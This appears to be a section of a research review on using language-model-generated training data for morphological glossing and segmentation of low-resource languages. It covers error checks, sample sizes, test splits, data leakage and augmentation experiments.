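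*Hybrid Neural-LLM Pipeline for Morphological Glossing in Endangered Language Documentation* (Liang, Mawkanuli and Levow, 2026) found that how accurately language models label morphemes depends heavily on the examples in the prompt. It tested four models on Jungar Tuvan, a Turkic variety of Xinjiang in China, with the morpheme boundaries already marked. The best, DeepSeek-V3.2, labelled 12% of morphemes correctly with three random examples, 51% with three similar to the test sentence, and 66% with ten similar ones. This supports Yang and Nicolai's practice of filling each prompt with words that share a stem. It also suggests that a generator becomes much less reliable when it writes something unlike its seed examples, though that is when new training examples would be most useful.

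Newer models may do better. *M-GATE* (2026) tests models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on grammar and translation. Such a benchmark can help in choosing a generator, but it doesn't measure how many of the training examples the generator writes are wrong. The speakers in Sinanta and colleagues' study read the output of recent small models, but they rated its fluency, and the texts had no labels to check.

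### Labels that are missing from the training data

GlossLM is a model trained on about 450,000 glossed examples from 1,800 languages, not a chatbot that follows a prompt. Alper and colleagues measured how often a version fine-tuned on one language produces a gloss that never appears in the training data for that language, and they call such glosses hallucinations. The last column of the table shows the average share of morphemes in the gold answers that are also missing from the training data.

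| Language | Training sentences | GlossLM's glosses missing from training data | Gold morphemes missing from training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitksan | 31 | 44.84% | 44.6% |
| Lezgi | 701 | 7.07% | 6.4% |
| Natügu | 791 | 5.31% | 4.2% |
| Nyangbo | 2,100 | 0.42% | 2.1% |
| Tsez | 3,558 | 0.95% | 0.7% |
| Uspanteko | 9,774 | 4.02% | 6.9% |
| Arapaho | 39,501 | 4.48% | 4.3% |

Across all predictions, the hallucination rate is 4.27%. The Gitksan rate is high, but about the same share of the correct Gitksan morphemes is missing from the 31 training sentences, so a model that never used an unfamiliar gloss would get many of those wrong. Some of GlossLM's unfamiliar glosses were right, such as "police" for an English loanword in Gitksan, and others were clearly wrong, such as "unable" in a Tsez sentence that means "'I can', he answered." The two columns are not exactly comparable, because the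 last one also counts a known morpheme as missing if it has a new spelling.

The hallucination rate also leaves out errors involving glosses that appear in the training data. In Gitksan, GlossLM made about 68 errors for every 100 gold morphemes. Even if every unfamiliar gloss was wrong, roughly a third of the errors must have involved familiar ones.

In *Interdisciplinary Research in Conversation*, Rice, von der Wense and Palmer (2025) asked three linguists to correct GlossLM's output for 25 sentences each, in Teotitlán del Valle Zapotec, Kotiria or Arapaho. Each linguist had at least ten years' experience glossing the language they checked. All three said that starting from scratch would have been easier and faster, even the Arapaho linguist, although GlossLM's chrF++ score was 79 for Arapaho and only 15 for Kotiria. The Arapaho linguist's main objection was that GlossLM did not segment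 words, so it was unclear which part of a word each gloss belonged to.

The Kotiria linguist said that GlossLM "just invents lots of glosses", such as NARR. This label appears in none of the 297 Kotiria training examples but 314 times in examples from unidentified languages. GlossLM also glossed Kotiria verbs as if they had person prefixes, which they do not. Rice and colleagues think such glosses very likely fit other languages in the training data better. Errors carried over from other languages tend to repeat. But linguists also use different labels for the same thing, so some of the unfamiliar labels may have been defensible.

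### What each check misses

The simplest check is whether an example has as many glosses as segments, and most models pass it easily. Ginn and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B ten similar examples per prompt and measured how well the structure of its segmentations matched that of its glosses. Gemma averaged 0.984 out of 1 on this measure, but its segmentation F1 was only 0.421, compared with 0.862 for their trained model, PolyGloss.

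A lookup against the known morphemes and labels would catch *laigeas* and PST.UW. It would miss the doubled Gitksan ending and the mislabelled Tsez verb, because both consist of real items. When Ginn and colleagues (2024) put a list of permitted grammatical labels in the prompt, the model used listed labels almost every time, but its accuracy did not improve. A lookup also rejects correct items that are missing from its list. CWoMP can use only morphemes on its list, so it failed on the Uspanteko word for "grandmother", which was *tiit'* in the training data and *tit'* in the test data. In Gitksan, a list drawn from 31 sentences would exclude nearly half of the correct morphemes in the test set.

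Some languages have a rule-based morphological analyser, a program in which linguists have encoded the stems, the endings, their order and the sound changes. It could reject *athsraitheadh* and the doubled ending. It would probably accept *gaothmhoill* if its rules allow any two nouns to combine, and it would list both possible labels for *oqno* but would not identify which one fits the sentence. Building a good analyser takes a lot of expert work. A team that has one could use it to generate correctly labelled words directly, which leaves less for a language model to add.

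In round-trip labelling, a model labels the synthetic text again without seeing the original labels, and a script keeps only the examples on which the two versions agree. If the generator does the relabelling, it will probably repeat its own mistakes. A separate model trained on gold data can mislabel rare stems, which causes the script to discard correct examples. Liang and colleagues trained a small glossing model on 760 Tuvan sentences. It correctly labelled 86% of stems that appeared more than 20 times in training, but only 2 of 69 stems that appeared one to five times. If it were equally accurate on correct synthetic examples, the script would keep 86 of every 100 with a frequent stem and about 3 of every 100 with a rare one. The filtered dataset would contain fewer errors, but most of its examples would have stems that were already frequent in the training data.

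A second language model can judge the synthetic examples. It should be good at spotting text in the wrong language, but if it was trained on the same web pages as the generator, it may accept the same false forms. Suppose 150 of 1,000 synthetic examples are bad, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. It keeps 765 good examples and 90 bad ones, so the share of bad examples falls only from 15% to 10.5%. A trained model such as PolyGloss may be a more independent judge. Its error rate in nine languages correlated closely with its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the correct output, so a team with some gold examples could estimate how reliable it is.

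Speakers can catch errors that no program can, but they also miss some. A fluent speaker without linguistic training may recognise that a word is wrong but not that a boundary is in the wrong place. Speakers may also disagree about what counts as an error, because dialects differ and so do opinions on borrowed words. Even fluent readers may miss an invented word that sounds Irish and has an obvious meaning, such as *tripléid*, which GPT-4.0 used for "triplets" instead of the correct *tríríní*. It is probably most reliable to have a speaker and a linguist read the examples together, though they will have time for only a sample.

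### How many examples to read

Suppose that two such readers check 200 randomly chosen examples and find 30 bad ones, or 15%. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p in a sample of n is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/200) ≈ 0.05

The true share is therefore probably between 10% and 20%. With a sample of 50, like the one Adjovi and colleagues read, a finding of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 points. These margins cover only sampling error. If the readers overlook a third of the bad examples, a finding of 15% means the true share is 22.5%.

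A dataset can still have an error rate of about 1.5% when a sample of 200 examples contains no bad ones. If a share p of the dataset is bad, the chance of drawing 200 good examples in a row is (1 − p)^200, which is 5% when p is about 1.5%. In a dataset of 12,500 words, the largest that Yang and Nicolai added, 1.5% is nearly 190 bad words.

The average can also hide where the errors are. The 30 bad examples might be distributed like this:

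| Type of example | Examples read | Bad | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common endings | 180 | 15 | 8% |
| Rare endings | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| All | 200 | 30 | 15% |

Most of the synthetic examples with rare endings are wrong, and the gold data has few correct ones to outweigh them. Someone who saw only the last row might not notice this and might reasonably decide to use the data. If an ending appears in 1% of the synthetic examples, a random sample of 200 will contain about two examples with that ending, which is too few to judge their accuracy.

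The readers can avoid this problem by drawing a separate sample for each type, such as 100 examples with common endings and 100 with rare ones. They can then estimate the overall error rate by weighting each type's error rate by its share of the dataset. They should also write down what is wrong with each bad example, because repeated mistakes can often be removed with a script, while unrelated ones need a different remedy.

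Liang and colleagues' results show how an average can mislead. Their small glossing model labelled 48% of all stems correctly, but only 3% of rare ones. When DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected its output, accuracy rose to 68% on all stems and 43% on rare ones, but fell from 92% to 87% on grammatical morphemes. A single score would have shown a clear improvement and hidden the new grammatical errors.

### Machine-written pages in small Wikipedias

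Generated text also ends up on the public web, where developers collect training data for the next models. Small Wikipedias are especially exposed, because they have few editors to correct what others post. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that between 40% and 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations.

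Wikimedia's Language Committee agreed to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia because it had so few contributors. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. A committee member commented in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* that most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental Greenlandic translation programs, and later tools such as Google Translate, had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

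Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) notes that sites used to improve AI systems' multilingual abilities are full of machine-translation mistakes. In English or German, there is far more correct text than text with such mistakes. In a small language, Wikipedia may be one of the few large sources of text, so the mistakes could make up much of what a model learns from. A generator trained on those pages could repeat the mistakes in synthetic data, and a judge trained on the same pages would probably accept them.

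Machine-written text can also contaminate the data used for comparison, such as WikiANN's Wikipedia sentences and HPLT's web pages. If such text gets into a test set, a downstream model can score higher by imitating it.

Closing an edition stops new pages from appearing, but the old ones remain in datasets that people have already downloaded. Researchers add to this problem when they release synthetic sentences without clearly marking them.

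## Tests that separate generalisation from repeated frequent patterns

Reading generated examples can show how many are wrong, but not what a model learns from them. Even flawless examples may only help a model with endings it already knew fairly well. To tell whether this has happened, researchers have to check which test items improved and whether other kinds of extra training data would have produced the improvement too.

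### Four kinds of test item

Kodner and colleagues sort the items in an inflection test by what was in the training data. In their example, the training set contains only *see* with its present participle *seeing* and *sit* with its past tense *sat*. The model must then produce four other forms.

| Form to produce | Verb in the training set? | Grammatical category in the training set? |
|---|---|---|
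| Past tense of *see* | Yes | Yes |
| Infinitive of *sit* | Yes | No |
| Past tense of *eat* | No | Yes |
| Third person singular present of *run* | No | No |

None of these items repeats a training example, so an ordinary random split could put all four in the test set. To measure how much they differ in difficulty, Kodner and colleagues trained four models on Arabic, English, German, Spanish, Swahili and Turkish, and chose the data in three ways. Uniform sampling draws forms at random from a database of inflected words, as most competitions have done. Frequency-weighted sampling favours forms common in real text and puts the most common ones in the training set. Overlap-aware sampling ensures that about half of the test items belong to categories missing from the training set. The table shows average results with small training sets of 500 examples.

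| Sampling method | Test items in familiar categories | Accuracy in familiar categories | Accuracy in unfamiliar categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 80.33% | 70.47% | 33.57% |
| Frequency-weighted | 90.44% | 79.25% | 22.77% |
| Overlap-aware | 48.81% | 79.60% | 31.13% |

With uniform sampling, four-fifths of the test items were in familiar categories, and the models got those right about twice as often as unfamiliar ones. With four times as much training data, the familiar share rose to 96%, leaving only about 40 unfamiliar items in a test of 1,000.

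An overall score is a poor guide to how well a model handles unfamiliar categories. With uniform or frequency-weighted sampling, overall accuracy correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in familiar categories but only 0.16 with accuracy in unfamiliar ones. On average, one neural model did best in familiar categories and a different one did best in unfamiliar categories.

Some unfamiliar forms are impossible to predict, such as the past tense *went* from *go*. But in Swahili and Turkish, most grammatical features have their own affix (a prefix or an ending), so a model could often build an unfamiliar form from affixes it knows. Accuracy in unfamiliar categories was still about 40 points lower in both languages.

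### How a loss can look like a gain

Suppose that 90% of test items are in familiar categories. Synthetic data raises accuracy on these by 2 points and lowers it on the rest by 4. The overall change is

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = +1.4

This looks like an improvement, slightly larger than the average gain of 1.23 points that Yang and Nicolai report. On a test set with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar items, the same two models would show a 1-point loss. The overall change is positive whenever more than two-thirds of the items are familiar.

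Reporting the two groups separately would reveal the loss only if the test has enough unfamiliar items. If 100 of 1,000 test words are unfamiliar, a loss of 4 points on them is a net loss of four words. Even if the synthetic data caused four new errors and corrected none, the paired test used for the Gitksan results would give p = 0.125. Six new errors and no corrections would give p = 0.03. For a 4-point loss to amount to six words, the test needs 150 unfamiliar items, which means 1,500 words at the same proportions or 300 words if half are unfamiliar.

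### Words that are missing from the training set

Goldman, Guriel and Tsarfaty (2021), in *(Un)solving Morphological Inflection*, looked at unfamiliar words instead of unfamiliar categories. In the usual split, some forms of a word are in the training set and others are in the test set. A model that has seen *Kinder*, the plural of German *Kind* ("child"), only has to add the regular ending *-n* to get the dative plural *Kindern*. Without having seen *Kinder*, it has to guess which plural ending *Kind* takes, and might reasonably produce *Kinden* or *Kinds*.

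The researchers re-split the data for 90 languages so that no word had forms in both the training and test sets. The average accuracy of four models fell from 88% to 58%. Three of the models scored between 88% and 90% on the usual split, but between 53% and 76% on the new one. Accuracy fell by as much as 95 points in some low-resource languages, but only slightly in languages with 40,000 or more training examples.

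Kodner and colleagues could not replicate this. In their experiments, accuracy differed by less than two points between words in the training set and words outside it. They suggest the two studies' results may differ because of how they split the data, which models they used, or how many unfamiliar categories Goldman and colleagues' test sets happened to contain.

The number of different words in the training set may also matter. Goldman and colleagues kept all the forms of a word together, so a small training set could consist of many forms of a few words. Kodner and colleagues drew forms one at a time from large databases, so 500 examples could include hundreds of different words. Liu and Hulden found that models trained on every form of 100 words did very badly on other words. If a lack of different words is the problem, Yang and Nicolai's method does little to solve it, because it adds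 new forms of stems already in the training set.

### Results that change with the split

The result from a single split can also be wrong by chance. In *Data-driven Model Generalizability in Crosslinguistic Low-resource Morphological Segmentation*, Liu and Prud'hommeaux (2022) tested seven segmentation models in 11 languages. For each language and dataset size, they drew 50 random datasets and checked whether the results from the first one held for the others. In most settings, the best model on the first dataset was the best on fewer than half of the 50. The full ranking of models held for between 2% of datasets (Russian, with 2,000 words) and 56% (Zulu, with 4,000).

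These percentages make the problem look a little worse than it is, because the top models often differed by less than one point and a ranking of seven models changes if any two swap places. But many of the reported gains from synthetic data are also about one point, so they could easily disappear with another split.

Scores were much less stable on small test sets. When Liu and Prud'hommeaux tested their best Russian model type on random sets of words, morpheme F1 ranged from 57 to 90 with 50 words and from 71 to 79 with 1,000. Yang and Nicolai's largest gain, on Gitksan, amounts to five words in a test set of 109.

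Liu and Prud'hommeaux also found that one of the best predictors of a high score was the share of morphemes in the test set that occur in the training set. Dataset size mattered less and had no significant positive effect in most languages. A generator that only recombines stems and endings from the training set adds examples without raising that share.

Harder test sets can give less reliable results. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, a 2024 study of segmentation in 19 languages, compared random splits with adversarial ones, which make the test set as different from the training set as possible. Random splits gave model rankings that held up better on new test words. Kodner and colleagues' overlap-aware scores differed by an average of 12 points between the best and worst of five splits, compared with 4.5 points for uniform sampling.

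Tests should probably use several random splits and report a separate score for each kind of item. In segmentation, the kinds would depend on whether the training set contains the word's stem, its endings, and any spelling change where they meet.

### Recombining fragments of gold examples

Some researchers have changed which patterns appear in the training data and how often. *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (Andreas, 2019) tests whether recombining gold examples helps a model produce combinations it has not seen. The method uses no language model, so any gain must come from information already in the gold data.

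The method assumes that two fragments that occur in the same context are interchangeable elsewhere. Given "The cat sang", "The wug sang" and "The cat daxed", it treats *cat* and *wug* as interchangeable and generates "The wug daxed". It can also swap fragments in an input and its output at the same time, so the new pair still matches.

Andreas first tested this augmentation on SCAN, an artificial dataset in which a model translates commands into actions. For example, "walk left twice" becomes "turn left, walk, turn left, walk". In one test, the word *jump* appears in training only as a command by itself, and the model has to interpret longer commands that contain it. Without augmentation, the model got 0% right. Adding 395 recombined examples to the 12,620 original ones raised accuracy to 87%. In another test, in which the phrase *around right* was missing from the training data, augmentation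 raised accuracy from 0% to 82%. More practice on common patterns can't explain these gains, because the tests consist of combinations that the original training data lacks.

The gains were smaller on real questions. GeoQuery contains 880 English questions about US geography, each with a matching database query. In the standard split, no question appears in both training and test, but the same query can. A harder split keeps the queries separate too. For queries in the database language SQL, recombination left accuracy at 68% on the standard split but raised it from 39% to 49% on the harder one, so testing only on the standard split would have missed the gain.

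The method also failed to help on SCHOLAR, a similar dataset. Andreas found that its queries reuse fewer parts, which leaves less to recombine.

In another experiment, Andreas generated new sentences only for fragments that occurred fewer than 20 times, and trained models to predict text in six languages. In Kinyarwanda, this added 913 sentences to the original 3,358. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 241 to 239. This improvement of less than 1% is an average over all words, most of which were not targeted, so the effect on the rare fragments could be larger.

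### Test answers among the generated examples

Recombination can produce test examples even if the method never sees the test set. Andreas found that this happened for 5% of examples in the *jump* test and 1% in the *around right* test, far too few to explain the gains on those tests.

Leakage could matter more on GeoQuery. On the harder SQL split, accuracy rose by 10 points, and recombination increased the share of test examples that were also in the training data by 9 percentage points. If the model got all of these newly leaked examples right after augmentation and none before, leakage would account for almost the whole gain. But it would probably have got some right without augmentation. If it had got 39% of them right, as on the rest of the test, leakage could explain at most 0.09 × 61 ≈ 5.5 points. Leakage also doesn't always raise accuracy, since on the standard SQL split the overlap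 rose by 5 points and accuracy did not change.

When a synthetic data method generates a test example, the downstream model only has to reproduce a memorised answer, so its success on that item is not evidence that it can generalise. Generating the example isn't cheating, because the method derived the answer from the training data and could probably do the same for some new questions.

The risk of generating test words is high in Yang and Nicolai's experiment, because GPT-4o combined stems from the training set with known endings, and many test words probably consist of the same parts. Suppose these stems and endings can form 2,400 words, including 60 of the test words. If a generator produces 240 of the 2,400 at random, about six will be test words, and the Gitksan gain corresponds to five. A generator may also have been trained on a public test set, which would make such matches more likely.

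### Generating rare forms on purpose

In *Learning to Recombine and Resample Data for Compositional Generalization*, Akyürek, Akyürek and Andreas (2020) give the best evidence that generated examples can help with rare forms. Their downstream model reads a word and writes its dictionary form and grammatical labels. The training set for each language had 1,000 words, including eight in the past tense and eight in the future tense. They tested these rare tenses separately from other forms.

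They trained a small neural network to generate new examples, either from scratch or by reusing parts of existing ones. Of the generated examples, they kept only those with rare labels and added 180 of them to the training set. As a control, they gave more weight to the rare gold examples without adding generated ones. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, averaged over five choices of training words.

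| Training data | Spanish, rare | Swahili, rare | Turkish, rare | Average, rare | Average, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 66 | 75 | 69 | 70 | 88 |
| Gold, with more weight on rare examples | 65 | 77 | 69 | 70 | 87 |
| Gold plus generated examples, no selection | 66 | 77 | 70 | 71 | 88 |
| Gold plus generated examples with rare labels | 70 | 84 | 73 | 76 | 87 |
| Gold plus recombined examples with rare labels | 72 | 85 | 77 | 78 | 88 |

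Giving the 16 rare gold examples more weight made almost no difference, so the model needed new examples of these tenses. Generating examples without selecting them also helped little, because almost none had rare labels. Using recombination and selection together raised the average score for rare forms by 8 points and left the score for common forms unchanged.

Accuracy also improved on past and future forms whose exact set of labels never appeared in training, rising from 63 to 69 in Spanish, from 72 to 83 in Swahili, and from 68 to 75 in Turkish. The Spanish result is slightly less reliable because the researchers used the Spanish past tense to tune their method.

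Akyürek and colleagues checked 50 generated Turkish examples by hand and found that only 14% were entirely correct. Some contained malformed words that would never appear in a test, and others had mostly correct labels. In this task, a malformed word with the right labels may work much like a random stem, because the model learns to output the labels, not the word. F1 also gives credit for partly correct answers. Similar errors could do more damage in segmentation, where the model has to output the morphemes themselves.

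The network learned only from the 1,000 gold words, so the improvement on rare forms did not require outside knowledge of the language. Yang and Nicolai's method selects words with spelling changes, but it does not favour rare endings. A team using a large language model could count the endings in its gold data and keep more of the generated words that have rare endings.

### Correct examples of familiar patterns

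Adding more examples of patterns that a model already handles may make it less accurate. Muradoğlu and Hulden (2022), in *Eeny, meeny, miny, moe. How to choose data for morphological inflection*, trained inflection models on 3,500 gold forms in each of 30 languages, then added 250 more gold forms chosen in different ways. In most languages, accuracy improved most when they added forms the model had got wrong, and nearly as much when they added forms it was least confident about. Adding forms it had already got right could lower accuracy, even though they were all correct.

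If this result is reliable, a generator that writes mostly easy, common forms could make a model worse even if every form it writes is correct. But the 250 forms came from the 1,000 that the researchers had used to test the first model, and the researchers do not describe a separate test set for the later models.

Suppose the first model got 800 of the 1,000 items right. If the researchers moved 250 of those 800 to the training set and tested on the remaining 750 items, an unchanged model would get 550 right, or 73%. If they moved all 200 items it got wrong and 50 it got right, the same model would score 100%. If they instead kept testing on all 1,000, the second model would have trained on the answers to the items the first one got wrong. Either way, choosing the items the first model got wrong would seem more effective than it is. A test set that plays no part in choosing the training data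 would avoid this problem.

### Diversity and difficulty

Several studies recommend diverse synthetic data, but their measures of diversity can miss rare grammatical forms. Zhu and colleagues counted the share of distinct five-word sequences in each dataset. Some of their sets of generated stories scored higher on this measure than the real stories. But when they added generated stories to 2,000 real ones, performance declined as the generated share grew. They attribute the decline to differences between the generated and real stories, such as length.

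Twenty sentences about twenty different animals contain many distinct word sequences, even if every verb is in the present tense. For a morphological task, it would be more informative to count how many different endings the generator wrote, how often it wrote each one, and how many stems each appeared with.

Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, measured how easily a model learns each example. After each pass through the data, they recorded the probability p that the model gave to the example's label. Over T passes, an example's confidence is

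confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

An example's variability is the standard deviation of the same probabilities. If they are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the confidence is 0.5 and the variability is about 0.24. Examples with low variability are easy to learn if their confidence is high and hard if it is low.

They applied this to English data generated by open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. For sentiment and emotion classification, most of the synthetic datasets were easier to learn than human-made ones. The largest Gemma model produced no hard examples for emotion classification. Prompts that asked for ambiguous examples did not consistently change the results, so selecting examples afterwards, as Akyürek and colleagues did, may work better than asking a generator for difficult ones.

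Lago and colleagues also trained parsers on generated analyses, which *AfriSUD* did not do. A parser trained on human-made analyses got 93.2% of grammatical relations right, while one trained on analyses from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model got 24.9%, even after scripts had repaired malformed sentence structures. The gap was much smaller for part-of-speech tagging (93.0% against 80.5%). This again suggests that generated data works less well when the output has more structure.

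In one set of experiments, the synthetic examples that the model most often got right during training generally made better training data than the hardest ones. However, the experiments did not measure performance on rare forms. A hard example may be hard because it is unusual or because its label is wrong, so selecting easy examples may remove errors but also some of the rare forms that the model most needs to see. An easy example can also be rare or wrong. If a generator always gives a rare ending the same wrong label, the downstream model can learn that label easily and confidently.

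The generated examples were also repetitive, so the researchers removed near-duplicates and often had to generate 3 to 25 times as many as they needed. A dataset of 10,000 generated words may therefore be far less varied than its size suggests.

### Five training sets to compare

None of these studies separates all the possible reasons why examples from a large language model might help segmentation. A fairly simple experiment could do much of this. Suppose a team has 1,000 gold words and wants to know whether adding 750 generated ones helps. It would train the same model on each of these sets, with the same number of updates every time:

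1. Gold alone. The 1,000 gold words, with more passes to make up for the smaller set.
2. Gold with repeats. The gold words plus 750 repeats, chosen so that each stem and ending is about as common as it is when the generated words are added. If the generated words contain an ending 40 times, the repeats should contain it about 40 times too.
3. Random stems. The gold words plus 750 words with random letters for stems and the same endings as the generated words.
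4. Generated. The gold words plus 750 generated words.
5. Generated and checked. The gold words plus 750 generated words that passed a validity check by a speaker and a linguist.

The generator has to write more than 750 words so that the checked set is as large as the unchecked one. The two sets should also have the same mix of endings. Otherwise, a check that rejects mostly words with rare endings would change the frequency of each ending as well as the number of errors.

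Duplicating the gold data is an important control because it can improve results by itself. *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, a 2024 study of text classification, found that duplication sometimes beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin. Among the augmentation methods tested, only generation with large language models consistently beat the others. That is encouraging for classification, but nobody appears to have published the same comparison for segmentation.

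The next table shows the gain over gold alone that each explanation predicts. "Items that improve" refers to the model trained on generated words.

| Cause of the gain | Gold with repeats | Random stems | Generated | Generated and checked | Items that improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training updates | None | None | None | None | None, because updates are equal |
| Practice on common patterns | Same as generated | Similar to generated | Some | Same as generated | Common endings |
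| Practice at copying | Little or none | At least as large as generated | Some | Same as generated | Words with unfamiliar stems |
| New combinations of known parts | Little or none | Smaller than generated | Some | Larger than generated | Familiar stems with endings they lacked in training |
| The generator's knowledge of the language | Little or none | Smaller than generated | Some | Largest | Rare endings and spelling changes that the seeds do not explain |

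The causes can operate together. If repeats add one point, random stems add two and generated words add three, most of the gain from generated words is available without a language model. If checked words add six points, errors are reducing the benefit of the generated data, and it may be worth paying people to check more of it.

The experiment would not fully separate the effect of new combinations from the effect of the generator's knowledge of the language, because either would make generated words more useful than repeats and random stems. A sixth set could help, in which a script recombines stems and endings from the gold data, much as Andreas's method does, without outside knowledge of the language. If these words helped as much as the generated ones, the team would have no reason to use a large language model.

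### Splits, frequency bands and matching words

Low-resource test sets are too small to show differences in rare forms, but a team can test on every gold word by using each one for training in some runs and for testing in another. Yang and Nicolai's Gitksan data has about 540 words. If a team divided them into five groups and tested on each in turn, it would get a result for every word instead of only 109. If one word in ten has a rare ending, the team could test about 54 words with rare endings instead of about 11.

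The generator needs new prompts for each split, with seeds and any list of endings taken only from that split's training words. If the team reused one set of generated words for all five splits, some test words would have been seeds.

The team should also train each model with at least three random seeds. Five training sets, five splits and three seeds make 75 training runs per language, which is feasible for a small model. More seeds reduce the effect of lucky training runs, but they do not add test words, so the team can't count three results for one word as three independent words.

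The team should then report accuracy by how often a word's rarest ending occurs in the gold training data, for example never, 1 to 5 times, 6 to 20 times, and more than 20 times. Also counting endings in the generated data would move words into higher bands and make the training sets impossible to compare. The team should score words with and without spelling changes separately. It should choose the bands before seeing any results, because with enough ways of dividing the words, one group will probably show a gain by chance.

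Before training, a script should replace any generated word that is also in the test set. It should compare only the words and replace matches even if their segmentations differ, because a test word with a wrong segmentation would teach the model a wrong answer. The team could also report the score without this step, since that score is closer to what a linguist would get in practice.

The team can use the removed words to measure how often the generator segmented words correctly. Each is a real word of the language with a gold segmentation, so the team doesn't need to ask a speaker. Words in a small test set are more likely to be common, so the error rate for rare words is probably higher than the measured rate.
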